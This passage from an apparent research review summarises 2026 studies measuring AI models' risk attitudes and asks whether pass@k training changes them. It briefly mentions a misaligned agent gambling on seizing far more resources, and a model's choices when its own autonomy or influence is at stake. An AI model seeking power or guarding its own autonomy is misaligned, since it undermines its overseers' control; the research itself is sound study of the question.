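When every tool in a training environment reports its result faithfully, looking up the state before a retry never changes the outcome, so an outcome reward gives the model no reason to learn this check. A flat penalty per tool call would discourage it, because a harmless lookup would be penalised as much as a second payment. A trainer who wants the model to check before retrying needs to include lost replies in training and penalise duplicate actions, or leave the check to a program outside the model, as Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues did.

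### Measured attitudes to risk

An agent may learn in training to take careless first steps because it can usually recover from them. This does not tell us whether it would also gamble on an investment or turn down a sure payment. Several studies in 2026 measured such choices directly.

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, had models choose between a coin flip for 20 tokens or nothing and a sure amount that varied from 5 to 15 tokens. A risk-neutral model should switch to the sure amount at about 10. GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57, which is risk-averse, while GPT-5.6 was almost exactly neutral. Most of the newer models were close to neutral across a wide range of scenarios. The main exception was Claude Opus 5, which was strongly risk-averse in 6 of 13 realistic scenarios, particularly when the stakes were an AI system's own autonomy or influence. Older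 models usually calculated the expected value correctly too, but they more often chose against it because of details in the scenario. Mikaelson and colleagues don't know which part of training caused the change, and they caution that choices between lotteries may not predict what a model does as an agent.

Evidence that a model's attitude to risk carries over between tasks is mixed. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026), six models and 100 people flew a simulated drone, sorted patients by urgency and invested money. Each reported how risky a situation seemed before choosing, so the researchers could separate attitude to risk from perception of it. Five models kept almost the same order from most cautious to most daring in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the most daring with the drone and the most cautious in the other two.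 The researchers left out Grok 4 when they reported perfect agreement in the order, and agreement among five models is only modest evidence for a general trait.

The study closest to the question of training is *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026), which compared 20 models on three pairs of gambles. Reasoning models chose much as someone maximizing expected value would, while conversational models were less consistent and changed their choices with the wording and order of the options. Comparisons of related open models suggested that training for mathematical reasoning caused this difference. But when the researchers tested open models saved after each stage of training, they found no systematic effect from the stage with verifiable rewards. They suggest that the main source of the difference is the earlier stage, in which a model imitates written examples.

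That result fits the mathematics of pass/fail marks, which never reward a model for preferring a safe score to an uncertain one with the same average. It isn't conclusive, because three pairs of gambles may be too few to detect a small effect and the study didn't vary $k$.

Developers can train an attitude to gambles without changing $k$. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) described an agent that is moderately risk-averse about money, computing power and other resources. It would take a sure $40 over a coin flip for $100, but a 75% chance of $600 over a sure $5. They then trained a copy of each model without this description to respond more like a copy that had it in its prompt. All four models became more risk-averse, although the method worked much better on the two Gemma models than on the two Qwen models in the standard test. The aim is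 safety, since a misaligned agent with this attitude might accept a modest payment for cooperating when a risk-neutral one would gamble on seizing far more.

None of these studies compares a model trained for pass@1 with the same model trained for pass@k, so there is no direct evidence that either objective changes how a model chooses between gambles. To test this, an experiment could train two copies of one model on the same pass/fail problems, one with $k=1$ and the other with $k=8$, and then find the smallest guaranteed amount each copy would take instead of a coin-flip gamble. It should also give both copies an agent task with a fast route that can't be undone and a slower one that can, since a model's answers to lottery questions may not match its actions.
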